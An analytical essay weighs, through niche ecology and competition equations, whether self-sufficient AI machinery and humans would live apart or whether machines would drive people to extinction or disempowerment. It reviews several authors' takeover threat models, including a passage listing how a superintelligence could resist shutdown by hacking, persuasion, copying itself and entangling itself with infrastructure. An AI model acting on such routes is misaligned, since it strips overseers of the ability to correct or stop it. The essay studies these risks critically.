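# Do AI Hardware and Human Biology Occupy Separate Niches, and Would That Prevent Extinction?

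## Niches, competition and extinction: the concepts

AI hardware, which includes chips, cables, cooling equipment and the power plants behind them, needs electricity and spare parts but not food or breathable air. Writers on machines far more advanced than today's have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Some infer that such machines would have nothing to fight people over and would leave Earth to them, a view this report calls the separation thesis. Others infer that machines with no use for farmland or oxygen would have no reason to preserve either, and could make the planet unliveable just by building more of themselves.

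In *The Limits to AIs*, Ugo Bardi uses a single rule of ecology to derive both outcomes, in which people are either "paneled out" by solar farms or live apart from machines that have moved into space. The theory of substrate-needs convergence is more pessimistic. It holds that selection would push self-sufficient machinery to reshape its surroundings to suit its own physical needs. Much of the dispute therefore depends on what ecologists mean by a niche and what follows when two niches differ.

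### What a niche is

A niche is the set of conditions and resources within which a kind of organism, or a kind of machine, can persist. *Concluding Remarks*, by the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson (1957), defines it formally. Each factor that matters to a species, such as temperature or the saltiness of the water, has its own axis, marked with the lowest and highest values at which the species can survive and reproduce. Two of these ranges enclose an area, three enclose a volume, and each further factor adds another dimension. The resulting region is the fundamental niche, and the species could last indefinitely at any point inside it. When a competitor arrives, the species may keep only part of this region, called the realised niche, which consists of the conditions the competitor cannot tolerate and any shared conditions the species manages to hold.

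A niche in this sense is the set of conditions a species can tolerate. Hutchinson strictly distinguished it from physical space, and a given habitat may contain no spot that matches a species' niche. So the human niche could stay the same while the number of places on Earth that satisfy it shrinks.

Two populations can have different needs without occupying separate niches. A machine that tolerates deserts and hard vacuum may also tolerate a temperate valley, in which case the human range of conditions lies inside the machine's range. In Hutchinson's analysis of this case for living species, the species with the narrower niche survives only if it outcompetes the other somewhere within its own range, because it cannot live anywhere else.

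### Competitive exclusion, and how species get round it

Competitive exclusion is the principle that two populations limited by the same resource in the same place cannot coexist indefinitely. The Italian mathematician Vito Volterra derived it mathematically in 1926. Experiments by the Soviet biologist G. F. Gause, reported in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), made it famous.

Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal that eats bacteria, in small tubes. He started with twenty of each, replaced the liquid every day to keep the food supply level, and removed a tenth of the contents daily to count the animals. In a later series with scarcer food, *P. aurelia* alone reached 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* alone reached 64. Together they reached about 65 and 25 by the fifth day. Since a unit of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*, they were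 then eating all the food, and neither could grow except at the other's expense. *P. aurelia* grew back faster after each daily sample removed a tenth of both populations, and *P. caudatum* eventually disappeared.

*P. caudatum* died out because its competitor used the same food more efficiently and bred faster, though neither species attacked the other. But the result depended on the surroundings. In follow-up work with two colleagues, Gause found that *P. caudatum* bred faster than its competitor when the liquid lacked a particular bacterium whose waste slowed its growth.

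Species that draw on the same resource can still coexist if they divide it up, for example by type of food. Macmillan's textbook figure *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* shows a companion result to Gause's, in which *P. caudatum* survived alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*, which fed mainly on yeast instead of floating bacteria. Hutchinson cites a subtler division among the Galápagos finches, where two species have clearly different bill sizes on islands they share and intermediate bills where either lives alone.

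Division by place is easier to see. One freshwater shrimp in the British Isles breeds two or three times as fast as another and would displace it in any water that suits both, but the slower breeder tolerates salt and survives in brackish water, where the faster one does not live. Time can also separate niches, since an animal that feeds by night and one that feeds by day may live on the same food.

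Hutchinson thought the principle fundamental, but he treated it as an empirical generalisation and admitted that competition is extremely difficult to observe outside the laboratory. The principle also applies only where the shared resource is scarce, so two populations are not at risk merely because both use sunlight.

### The equations, and an extinction without a contest

Gause described his tubes with what ecologists now call the Lotka–Volterra competition equations. For people and machines they read:

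dH/dt = rH × (K − H − αM) / K

dM/dt = sM × (L − M − βH) / L

Here H is the human population and M the amount of machinery, in any convenient units, and dH/dt and dM/dt are their rates of change over time. The growth rates r and s are those that people and machinery would have with unlimited room. K, the human carrying capacity, is the largest population that the environment can support when there is no machinery, and L is the corresponding limit for machinery when there are no people. Each unit of machinery takes away α human places, and each unit of human population takes away β machine places. The fraction at the end of each line is the share of room still vacant. Growth stops when this fraction reaches zero, and the population shrinks when it is negative.

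Suppose that K is 10, L is 100 and β is zero, so people have no effect on the machines. Machinery then grows to 100, and the human population settles at H = 10 − 100α. If machinery does no harm (α = 0), the population settles at 10. If each unit of machinery lowers human capacity by 0.05, the hundred units lower it by 5, leaving a population of 5. If each unit lowers it by 0.2, the total reduction is 20, which exceeds the capacity of 10, so the population falls to zero.

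The tipping point is K divided by L, or 0.1. It falls as the machine economy grows. With a ceiling of 1,000 units instead of 100, a harm of 0.01 per unit would be enough, so machines that are almost harmless individually can be fatal in sufficient numbers.

Cabella, Ribeiro and Martinez (2010), in *Full analytical solution and complete phase diagram analysis*, solved this one-way case exactly. In their solution, starting numbers make no difference once the harm exceeds the threshold, whereas they determine the winner when two species severely harm each other. A large human head start would therefore delay extinction, perhaps for a long time, but not prevent it. With α at 0.2 and a human growth rate of 2 per cent a year, the declining population would eventually halve about every 35 years.

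Ecologists call this kind of interaction amensalism, or one-way harm. *The roles of amensalistic and commensalistic interactions in large ecological network stability* (Mougi, 2016) gives the example of large animals that crush grass and small invertebrates as they walk, and notes that ordinary competition approaches one-way harm when one side is much stronger. Another standard example is bread mould, which kills bacteria with penicillin. *Effective carrying capacity and analytical solution of a particular case* (2011) uses this example to illustrate a simpler reading of the mathematics, in which the second species no longer appears explicitly and the harmed species has a lower carrying capacity. Biologists have also engineered amensalism. *Advances in synthetic microbial ecosystems approach for studying ecological interactions* describes hamster cells with an added gene circuit that lets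 them live only where a by-product of the bacterium *E. coli* is absent.

The separation thesis therefore needs an α close to zero, and a difference in diet does not guarantee one. Gause did write that the coefficient is zero when two species occupy different niches and their interests do not clash, but he counted the effects of waste as well as food in it. In his yeast experiments, growth stopped because alcohol had built up, even though sugar remained. One yeast made about 2.2 times as much alcohol per unit of volume as the other when air was short, and it held back the other's growth about three times as strongly as that yeast held back its own. The thesis is true but nearly trivial if "different niches" means that neither party's by-products harm the other, and its conclusion does not follow if the phrase means only that the two consume different things.

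The numbers in the example are invented, and the equations are crude. They treat α as fixed, whereas Gause found that such coefficients shifted as his cultures grew. They also assume that machinery is spread evenly among people, so a factory on the Moon has the same effect as one next door. And they leave out how people would react, by sheltering, regulating or fighting back. The example shows that extinction is possible without any contest for a resource, but not how likely it is.

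### The oxygen precedent

Organisms have altered the whole planet before. Biologists call it niche construction when organisms change their environment and thereby change what can live there. The largest known case is the oxygen in the air. Cyanobacteria, microbes that live by photosynthesis, split water and release oxygen as a by-product. For a long time, iron and other substances in the sea and rocks absorbed this oxygen, but between roughly 2.4 and 2.1 billion years ago it began to accumulate in the atmosphere. Most organisms at the time lived without oxygen, which damages organic molecules, including genetic material.

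Geologists have good evidence for the rise in oxygen. Rocks older than about 2.4 billion years carry a sulphur isotope pattern that could not have formed under an oxygen-rich atmosphere, and younger rocks lack it. The evidence for a die-off is much weaker. Nobody can measure the abundance of microbes from fossils that old, and the episode is not on the conventional lists of mass extinctions. Some researchers interpret isotope data as showing that the biosphere shrank by more than 80 per cent, but they place that fall at the end of the episode and link it to nutrient supply, not poisoning. It is reasonable to infer from chemistry that oxygen harmed organisms with other needs, but nobody knows how many kinds it wiped out.

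The precedent is also an imperfect example of one-way harm, because cyanobacteria may have gained from the decline of rivals for light and nutrients. Some of the organisms harmed by oxygen also had refuges. The deep ocean stayed largely free of oxygen until at least 580 million years ago, and microbes that cannot tolerate oxygen still live in mud. Whether people would have a similar refuge depends on how far the machines' effects reached.

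### Extinction, disempowerment and self-sufficient machines

Extinction means that no people are left. Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control over the future, and people could live through it, possibly in large numbers and some comfort. Animals in a well-run nature reserve are in roughly that position, since they may thrive but have no say in where its boundaries are. The equations above include only population size, so the population of 5 in the example might be a free society or a tolerated remnant. Even if the separation thesis were correct, it would not rule out disempowerment. If machines took the rest of the solar system and left Earth's surface alone, humanity would survive but have no say in most of its future.

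Both the hopeful and the fearful argument also concern a self-sufficient machine industry, meaning machinery that can mine, make, power and repair all its own parts without human labour. Today's AI is far from this, because people dig the ores, staff the chip plants, maintain the grid and replace failed servers. Even an AI that writes its own software or designs its successor remains dependent on people for as long as they do that physical work.

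Setting β to zero meant assuming that machinery would keep running at full capacity without people. Suppose instead that each unit of human population can keep ten units of machinery running, and that no machinery runs without people. At the full human population of 10, the ceiling for machinery is still 100. But with α, the harm per unit of machinery, at 0.2, which drove people extinct in the original example, the human population now settles at about 3.3 and machinery at about 33. No value of α brings the human population to zero, because the machinery that does the damage shrinks along with the people who maintain it.

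That protection comes from the machines' dependence on people, so it weakens with each kind of physical work that machines learn to do themselves. It also would not stop a sudden catastrophe, even though the machines would break down afterward too.

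## The argument that different needs would keep machines and people apart

People who hold the separation thesis do not usually expect advanced machines to be kind. They expect them to have no quarrel with people, much as people have no quarrel with the bacteria in hot springs. As an argument, the thesis goes roughly like this:

1. An agent that plans sensibly fights only over something scarce, and only when the thing is worth more to it than the fight would cost.
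2. Machines and people value different things. People need farmland, fresh water, air and a mild climate, while machines need electricity, minerals and somewhere to shed heat.
3. What machines value is more plentiful where people do not live.
4. So sensible machines would go to those places, and would gain nothing by fighting people for the rest.

The claim about fighting is plausible, but it protects people only while they can inflict serious losses. A machine far stronger than its opponents might lose almost nothing in a fight, and then even a slightly useful valley would be worth taking. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claims about what machines value and where they would find it. The conclusion also covers only conflict. Machines that wanted nothing people have could still do them one-way harm, so a defender has to add that machines living elsewhere would do their damage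 there.

### Svedic's machines that leave

Zeljko Svedic, a Croatian technology entrepreneur and self-described amateur in philosophy, made this argument in a blog post, "Singularity and the anthropocentric bias", which had drawn replies by May 2015. He attributed most conflict between species to competition for resources and to behaviour that makes no sense for a species' own long-term survival, such as polluting its planet. He thought a superintelligence would avoid both because it would need different resources and would reason better than people do.

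Svedic pointed out that many conditions hostile to people suit electronics. Polar cold helps with cooling, a vacuum helps with manufacturing, and strong, constant sunlight is ideal for solar panels. Because such machines would not age, they could travel for a few hundred years to reach a nearby star. He expected them to settle deserts, the ocean depths and deep space.

However, these advantages are not all found in one place. The poles are cold, but they are dark for months and their summer sunlight is weak. Orbit has strong sunlight but no air or water to carry heat away, so a machine there can only radiate it. Machines would have to trade one advantage against another, as industry does now, and some of the best compromises might be in places where people already live.

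*Would an artificial superintelligence just leave humanity alone?* (2015), a reply on the technology blog World of Weird Things, compares people in the future Svedic describes to bees near a rocket launch site. The builders have nothing against bees and destroy only the hives in their way. The comparison offers limited comfort, because the number of hives in the way depends on how many launch pads the builders want.

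One of the blog's objections is that a superintelligence would need a great deal of space and energy, and people would control both when it first appeared. It would have to deal with them before it could leave, and they might refuse to give up what it needed. The blogger therefore thinks conflict is more likely than separation. The objection identifies a gap in the argument for separation, since leaving Earth takes factories, fuel and rockets, which people would control at first. Given time, a machine could perhaps earn or buy them. But frightened people might try to shut it down first, which would give it a reason to fight unrelated to resources.

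The blogger's main complaint, though, is that both Svedic and his critics discuss the machine as if nobody had designed it. This matters to the separation thesis because a machine's material determines what it needs to keep running, but its goals come from how people built and trained it. A machine built to grow as much maize as possible would seek farmland, although it eats nothing. The claim that machines and people "value different things" treats needs and goals as the same thing, but the difference between silicon and flesh implies only that their needs differ.

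Svedic also considered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, the best-known example of a machine with an alien goal. This imaginary superintelligence uses up everything within reach to make as many paperclips as possible, which is its only goal. Svedic answered that Earth is probably not a very good place to make paperclips, or whatever else a superintelligence might want.

That answer works if the machine has to choose between Earth and space. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inhabited land on Earth is worth 10 to the machine, that seizing it would use resources worth 4, and that a site in space is worth 50 after subtracting the resources needed to get there. If the machine can have only one, it goes to space, because 50 is more than the 6 it would gain on Earth. If it can have both, it gains 56, so the richness of space gives it no reason to leave Earth alone. A defender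 of Svedic's answer has to show either that taking the land would use resources worth more than the land itself or that the machine would at some point have enough.

### Bardi's treeline

Bardi, who credits the AI model Claude as a collaborator on his essay, starts from a less hopeful premise than Svedic, that AI and people already compete for land. People use land mainly to grow food, and AI systems would use it mainly for solar panels. In the extreme case, panels would cover the whole planet and nothing biological would survive. He thinks this is possible but avoidable, and he uses an analogy with mountains to explain why.

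Bardi suggests that machines and people could divide the Earth as trees and grass divide a mountain. Trees usually beat grass by shading it, but above a certain height the cold interferes with the movement of nutrients between their roots and leaves. Grass is too short to have this problem, so it grows above the treeline on the same sunlight. Solar panels similarly work poorly in many places that suit people. In wet tropical forests, clouds cut the available sunlight by 40 to 60 per cent. Panels also do badly at latitudes above about 60 degrees, along cloudy coasts and in monsoon regions. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the world's ice-free land is bad for panels and decent for people. The best sites for panels are deserts such as the Sahara and the Atacama, where few people have ever lived.

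The analogy is weaker than it looks, because trees cannot grow above the treeline, whereas solar panels still produce some power under cloudy skies. If clouds remove half the light, twice as many panels make up the difference. In Hutchinson's terms, the cloudy regions are in the fundamental niches of both machines and humans, and machines would stay out only while they had better uses for their panels.

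Bardi recognizes this and says that solar panels could cover the cloudy regions too. He therefore relies on a second argument, that energy is so much easier to collect in space that machines would put most of their resources there. He imagines a vast ring of satellites in polar orbit, each with its own panels, and machines that mine the Moon, Mars and the asteroids for materials. He admits that nobody really knows whether those places could supply everything the machines would need. The boundary he describes on Earth therefore depends on how well mining and manufacturing work in space.

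The boundary is also hard to draw on a map. Bardi says solar panels do badly in wet tropical forest, yet his final division gives machines some of the equatorial regions and people the temperate and polar ones. Much of the land along the equator is wet forest, and most of the deserts he names lie well to the north or south. His division would also put a large share of today's population on the machines' side.

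Industry has already dug up much of what is worth mining, and Bardi expects machines to take the rest. People would then live in what he calls a "mined out" world and would probably fall back to a lower level of technology, perhaps to a purely agricultural society. They could recycle metal from the ruins of the present civilisation and get some electricity from wind and underground heat, but they would not expand into space. He expects their numbers to fall through trends already under way, without any killing.

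Machines and people would still compete in this future. Both use copper, and in Bardi's account the machines get it. In the competition equations, the loss of this shared resource lowers the human carrying capacity. Bardi argues that enough would remain for people to survive, but even in this hopeful outcome they would be disempowered.

One of Bardi's own examples raises doubts about whether different needs would ensure even survival. At least five human species were alive 50,000 years ago, and only one remains. Bardi argues that the others died out because they lived too much as our ancestors did, whereas chimpanzees and bonobos have kept a small foothold in African forests because people don't want to live in trees there. But both apes are now endangered, chiefly because people who have no wish to live as they do still hunt them for meat and clear their forests for timber and land.

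Bardi adds two reasons for hope that do not depend on machines and people having different needs. Machines might find people and other living things useful, because living cells might remain the best source of some organic compounds and biological brains use little energy. They might therefore want to keep the biosphere healthy and even stabilise the climate. Bardi also believes that superior minds tend towards mercy, though he calls this part of the essay highly speculative.

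### Machines that prefer the cold

In an older version of the argument, the machines leave in search of low temperatures. In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006), Ćirković and Bradbury wanted to explain why the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) has found no trace of advanced civilisations elsewhere in the galaxy. They proposed that such civilisations come to care mainly about processing information and move to the galaxy's cold outskirts, where few people have looked.

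Their reasoning begins with a limit on ordinary computing:

I_max = ΔE / (k × T × ln 2)

Here I_max is the largest number of bits that a computer can process with an amount of energy ΔE. T is the temperature at which it sheds its heat, in degrees above absolute zero, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.69. Because T is in the denominator, halving the temperature doubles the number of bits that the computer can process with the same energy. At 300 degrees above absolute zero, about the temperature of a warm day on Earth, a computer could process at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits with one joule. At 2.7 degrees, the temperature of the faint radiation that fills space, the limit is about 110 times higher.

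Starlight keeps a computer inside the galaxy from getting quite that cold, but starlight is weaker further out. In the outermost regions the temperature of a large object falls with the square root of its distance from the galactic centre, so a computer four times as far out could be twice as efficient. Matter also becomes scarcer, which limits how far it is worth going. Ćirković and Bradbury think the move would be worthwhile, since a compact civilisation could travel slowly as stored information, using few resources.

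They picture these civilisations as small and self-contained, more like city-states than colonial empires, and point out that history has had far more city-states. They also suggest that an advanced civilisation would deliberately leave younger ones alone, because a younger one might find a useful design that older ones had missed.

The physics is sound, but the formula gives a theoretical upper limit on efficiency that present chips are nowhere near. The assumption about motive is much less secure. Ćirković and Bradbury say the most controversial of their eight assumptions is that every advanced civilisation will tend to maximise the efficiency of its information processing. A machine might care more about the total amount of computing it can do, and moving somewhere colder can reduce that total. Neptune is about 30 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. A solar-powered computer there could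 run about 5.5 times colder and get 5.5 times as much computing from each joule, but each square metre of its panels would receive only one nine-hundredth of the sunlight. Even at the theoretical limit, it would do about 160 times less computing per square metre than a similar machine near Earth.

Cold therefore mainly benefits machines that carry their own fuel and need it to last, and Ćirković and Bradbury have controlled nuclear fusion in mind. Machines that run on sunlight would do better in the inner solar system, where Bardi puts them. Both versions take machines off Earth, but Bardi's keeps them nearby. The migration hypothesis is also about where civilisations end up over astronomical timescales. A civilisation could use up its home planet before moving to the galactic rim, and astronomers would still find the galaxy quiet. The comparison with city-states supports the argument only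 slightly, because a weaker neighbour is safe only if every powerful civilisation within reach stays small, and history had empires too.

### Protection through dependence

Svedic, Bardi and the two writers on SETI all have in mind machines that no longer need human help. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a more cautious case about present-day AI in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 article in *Noema* magazine. They say one species drives another to extinction in one of three ways: by competing with it for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing the climate or surroundings it depends on. They argue that none of these applies to AI "as it stands".

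Richards and colleagues argue that AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply it with energy, raw materials, chips and networks. They add that AI cannot hunt people, and could kill them in large numbers only if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, which governments can refuse to hand over. They also attribute AI's effect on the climate to human decisions, because people choose whether to build data centres. Their point about competition holds even when a data centre and a town bid for the same electricity, because the town is then competing with the data centre's owners rather than with the AI itself.

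They accepted that this could change. If mining, shipping, chip-making and power-station construction were all fully automated, a superintelligence might decide that people were unnecessary. In 2023 they thought such automation was a long way off, since robotics was advancing much more slowly than software. They expected each major step towards it to give people a chance to intervene. Until then, they argued, a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity, because people would matter to it as oxygen-producing plants matter to us.

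That comparison is less reassuring than it seems. People need plants but have still cleared a large part of the world's forests, because they do not need every forest. Machines that needed human maintenance crews would likewise need some people, but not necessarily all eight billion.

One of the article's examples also counts against the separation thesis. Richards and colleagues cite the spread of land plants in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, to show that intelligence does not decide which species survive. The plants altered the atmosphere and are thought to have helped cause a mass extinction in which three-quarters of all species disappeared. The example shows that a less intelligent form of life can destroy more intelligent ones, but also that it can do so without attacking them or competing for their food.

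While machines need human workers, they have a reason to keep some people alive. If machines came to need nothing that people use, they would have no reason to compete with people. In between, there could be a period when machines no longer need workers but still have a use for Earth's land and metals. Neither dependence on people nor separate needs would protect people during that period.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, most of them philosophers, answer the claim about checkpoints in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). They distinguish checkpoints before a superintelligence exists from those after, and have little faith in the later ones. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, sway public opinion, break into military networks through unknown software flaws and store copies of itself in many places. It could also become so closely tied to power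 grids and banks that switching it off would do serious damage.

They find the earlier checkpoints more promising, but those work only if people recognise a dangerous system in time and agree not to build it. AI models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, called for in 2023.

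Their reply is more convincing about control than about survival. Money, persuasion and hacking are mostly ways of getting people, or machines that people maintain, to do things. A superintelligence that relied on them might take charge of the economy and still need human workers to dig ore and repair turbines, so disempowerment could come well before the machines were able to survive without people. The reply also depends on defining a superintelligence as better than people at nearly everything. Such a system would presumably be better at getting past human safeguards too, but that is little evidence about the less capable systems that would come first.

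### Whether other species are a guide

Richards and colleagues add that natural selection often favours cooperation between species. Others have generalised this, arguing that powerful parties with conflicting aims usually settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference, and that people and advanced AI probably would too.

Many species live alongside others they could harm. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves wander close to their young, which would be easy prey. The wolves leave the young alone, apparently because rodents are easier to find near the monkeys, and the monkeys may gain some protection from other predators. People could do enormous harm to bees but have good reason to protect them, because bees pollinate crops. Swimmers and jellyfish can hurt each other but mostly keep apart, and most people never think about plankton.

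According to this argument, greater ability alone gives no reason to expect a worse outcome than usual, even though a superintelligence would be far stronger than any animal. Its ability would make it easier to destroy people, but also easier to avoid them or work with them. People do not hire ants for jobs in narrow spaces, partly because they cannot explain the job to an ant, but a superintelligence could explain a job to people.

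The examples of mutualism apply to people and machines only as long as people can provide something that machines can't get in another way with fewer resources. Farmers kept many horses until tractors did the work for less money, and then the number of horses fell sharply. People might be useful for their senses or their hands, or for training robots, but the better they trained the robots, the sooner the training job would end.

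Two groups can leave each other alone when fighting would hurt them or win nothing worth having. Rival gangs often divide a city between them because each can hurt the other. Jellyfish pose no such threat to people, but people would gain nothing by killing them all. Neither condition would hold for a superintelligence that could defeat people easily and wanted the ground under their cities.

Indifference gives the least protection. People are indifferent to most of the plants and insects in a rainforest, and many of those species have suffered badly as a result. Plankton have fared better because few human projects require getting rid of them.

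Another problem with this argument is that a single harmful relationship can drive a species extinct, even if most pairs of species do each other no serious harm. Species whose range was taken over by a far more capable one are a more informative comparison. Most of those cases involve humans, and the less capable species have fared poorly. Richards and colleagues themselves write that they know of no case in which a species other than our own drove a less intelligent one to extinction.

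The claim about ability has a similar weakness. A more capable agent can do everything with less effort, but there is no reason to expect the effort needed for destroying, avoiding and cooperating to fall by the same proportion. Ability also increases the scale on which an agent acts. People with chainsaws and cargo ships affect many more species than people with stone axes did, even when they are no more hostile to those species.

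### What the separation thesis has to assume

The thesis holds only if machines use largely different inputs from people, both to keep running and to pursue their goals. Bardi's example of copper is already an exception, although he thinks people could survive without it. Some optimists suppose that a vastly superior intelligence would use energy sources nobody has yet imagined. This is possible, but a new source would not necessarily be cleaner. The move from wood to oil increased both people's power and the side effects of their activity.

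The by-products of machine industry must also be nearly harmless to people or stay far away from them. None of the arguments from motive establishes this.

Finally, the argument requires machines to expand elsewhere instead of everywhere. In the invented numbers from the competition equations, the environment could support 10 units of people, and each unit of machinery on Earth reduced that by 0.2. Suppose there are 100 units of machinery and 95 of them move into space. The remaining 5 lower the human population by 1, to 9. If the total then grows to 2,000 units, with the same 5 per cent on Earth, there are 100 units on Earth. That is enough to reduce the human population to zero, even though 95 per cent of the machinery is still in space.

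## The argument that different needs would make Earth unliveable

The machinery left on Earth in the last example was deadly because every unit was assumed to do a fixed amount of harm. The theory of substrate-needs convergence is meant to explain where such harm would come from and why it would grow, even if the machines meant well at first. The theory comes from Forrest Landry. Remmelt Ellen, who describes Landry as his mentor, has explained it in several essays. Will Petillo summarized it in nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, and Ellen checked the summary for accuracy. Alignment here means giving an AI goals that are compatible with what people want. Petillo took no position on whether the argument is correct and tried only to show that it is plausible.

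*Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts about the theory, makes the much stronger claim that no self-sufficient machine system could be made compatible with biological life, even in principle, so the only protection is never to build one.

### A population of parts

Landry and Ellen start from the fact that equipment wears out, whereas many arguments about dangerous AI start from a single agent with a plan. A self-sufficient machine industry would have to keep replacing everything from its mining equipment to its chips. Ellen's *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* treats all this equipment as a changing population of parts. Whether the parts belong to one AI or many makes little difference to the theory, since separate AIs would share software quickly and swap components freely.

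New parts are never exactly like the old ones, and software keeps changing as it learns. Variants that last longer, help the factories that make them, or get copied more often become more common. Ellen uses "code" to mean anything in the system that persists and has effects, including the physical layout of the hardware.

Suppose the industry uses two designs of cooling pump, and one leaks a little poison into the nearest river but needs fewer repairs. If factories make more of whichever pump lasts longer, the leaky design spreads, even though no machine set out to poison the river. Ellen argues that evolution would happen if even one of the quadrillions of variants in such a system ever had the slightest advantage. He is surely right that some selection would take place, but that doesn't establish how strong it would be or in which direction it would push.

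The pump example also shows how the theory differs from instrumental convergence, in which an agent works out that more energy or hardware would help it reach its goal. The leaky pump can spread without any such reasoning. Better goals might therefore prevent a dangerous plan, but the river could still be poisoned unless the machines also detected and fixed the leak.

### The nine steps

In shortened form, Petillo's steps are these:

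1. No system, including a superintelligence, can fully sense, model and control its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will have effects that it cannot foresee.
3. Among those effects, some of its parts will come to act in ways that promote growth more than it intended.
4. Selection favours these parts over parts that serve the system's original goals.
5. Holding back this selection takes more control than any system can have.
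6. Parts and goals that best meet the parts' own needs therefore gradually replace the rest.
7. The physical needs of silicon machines and carbon-based life are incompatible.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The machines therefore expand until they have destroyed all biological life as a side effect, whatever values they began with.

The first two steps concern the limits of prediction and correction. Sensors pick up only part of what happens, and a simulation has to simplify. Whether this matters depends on what happens to small errors. Petillo points out that nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, but its pressure is predictable because the irregularities average out. When three bodies orbit one another, however, a tiny error in measuring their positions grows exponentially. The theory holds only if a world full of self-modifying machinery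 behaves more like the orbiting bodies than the gas.

Steps three to six describe selection for growth. Petillo compares the parts that promote growth to cancer cells. The immune system suppresses most cancer cells, but some survive and kill the patient. He leaves open whether a superintelligence would do better or worse than an immune system. Ellen gives one reason the superintelligence's job would be harder. A tumour harms the body, so evolution has favoured bodies that suppress tumours. But a change that helped machinery expand might benefit all the machinery around it. A safety system that suppressed the change to protect people would hold back the machine population, so selection would tend to weaken the safety system.

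One reader of Petillo's post objected that humans are a counterexample to this part of the argument. Evolution favours reproduction, but birth rates have fallen in much of the world because people want other things. This shows that goals can override selection for a few generations, but not that they can do so indefinitely, because groups that keep having large families will make up a growing share of the population if their children do the same.

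Step seven is that AI hardware and humans have incompatible physical needs. Silicon melts at a little over 1,400 °C, and Ellen notes that chips run best in the cold. Humans would burn in that heat and freeze in that cold. Chip-making also uses chemicals that are deadly to people. Petillo adds that merging people with machines would only move the conflict inside each individual.

He says very little about the competitive advantage in step eight, which he considers uncontroversially plausible. Ellen gives more detail. Because hardware is standardised, machines can exchange software in milliseconds and factories can produce new parts within weeks, whereas a person takes decades to grow up. Hardware also works over a wider range of temperatures and pressures than a human body can survive.

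Those advantages matter only once machines can make everything they need. Ellen doesn't expect that in the next few years. He also cites an argument by Igor Krawczuk that it may never happen, because a fully automated supply chain would be too expensive. People heal themselves, eat food grown almost anywhere and cope well with surprises, so companies might always find it cheaper to keep some of them in the chain.

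### Why difference is the danger

Petillo argues that the difference between machines and people, a reason to expect peace under the separation thesis, would remove a restraint on environmental damage. Human industry damages nature too, but people need the biosphere to survive, and they have learned from the collapse of local environments what happens when they ruin it. People therefore have a lasting reason to stop before the damage is total, but machines built from other materials would not.

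Dependence on a liveable Earth does restrain people, but not very reliably. People have depended on a stable climate throughout the industrial age and have warmed it anyway, partly because those who burn the fuel seldom suffer most of the harm. Values also restrain people. Many countries protect whales, which few people need for anything, and a machine could in principle have values that led it to protect people. Petillo would reply that selection erodes machines' values, whereas the human need for food and air doesn't go away.

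Landry makes a more general version of this claim. To pursue any goal, including helping people, an agent has to take energy and materials from its surroundings and use them. He calls this process metabolism and concludes that two agents can stay aligned only to the extent that they share a metabolism. Where their metabolisms differ, he expects their aims to diverge over time.

Ecology gives this claim little support as it stands. One of Gause's two species of *Paramecium* eliminated the other because both ate the same food. Plants and animals get their energy in very different ways, yet they are compatible because animals breathe the oxygen that plants release and plants take up the carbon dioxide that animals breathe out. Landry could count this exchange as a shared metabolism, but then compatibility would depend mainly on whether two agents have anything to exchange, and not much on whether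 they are made of the same material.

"No People as Pets" argues that people would have no labour to offer machines. Machines already do most heavy work, and they can keep going for days in conditions that would kill a worker. Computers process and share information much faster than brains do, although brains use less energy. People also cannot grow machine parts in their bodies, so they would have no role in the machines' reproduction once the factories ran without them. People could then survive only as pets, and selection would favour machines that did not spend resources on keeping them.

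An economist would object that people would still have something to sell even if machines were better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains from employing him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour away from surgery. Machines might similarly hire people to free their own hardware for more valuable work. This trade could continue, but the pay might not cover the food and land a person needs to live, especially if the machines could build more machines instead.

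One commenter suggested that people could merge with machines, leaving no clear line between the two. Ellen replied that the organic parts would perform worse than the artificial ones, so selection would remove them. The commenter answered that some AIs might enjoy human or animal experiences and keep living parts for that reason. Selection would then remove those parts only if it eliminated every preference that put the machines at a disadvantage, even those they tried hard to keep. Ellen's argument against merging therefore depends on the claim in step five that control must fail.

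### Whether control has to fail

Petillo and several of his readers agree that step five is the crux. If machines could keep their own evolution in check, the conclusion would not follow. Petillo says that a proof is beyond the scope of his post, and elsewhere in the discussion that he does not understand the mathematics. When a reader asked where to find the proof, Ellen did not supply it. He asked for patience, saying that the proof uses an unfamiliar formal language and that people would first need long conversations to understand the argument's outline.

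Ellen's essay gives informal reasons. A control system has to detect what is happening, model it, simulate what will follow, compare the result with some standard and correct any deviation, and each step lets some errors through. The controller learns by computing, while the machinery also changes through selection acting on physical details that nobody has measured. A controller able to keep up would itself have to be a self-sustaining, learning machine, so it would need its own controller, and so on without end.

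This is good evidence that control would be incomplete, but incomplete control can be enough. A thermostat cannot predict when someone will open a window, yet it keeps a room warm by responding after the temperature drops. Step five depends on the stronger claim that there would be less control than required, and Ellen's reasons do not show how much is available or how much is required.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful variant becomes 10 per cent more common relative to other parts each time the industry replaces its equipment. If the control system removes 5 per cent of the copies in each round, the variant still gains about 4.5 per cent per round and spreads. If the system removes 10 per cent, the variant loses 1 per cent per round and slowly dies out. The control system doesn't have to predict the variant or catch every copy, as long as it removes copies faster than selection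 adds them.

Ellen answers that variants would differ in how easily the controller could correct them, and those it failed to correct would spread. Farmers face this problem when they spray a field and only the resistant insects survive to breed. But selection does not always produce variants that escape control. Vaccination wiped out smallpox, although any strain that could infect vaccinated people would have had an enormous advantage.

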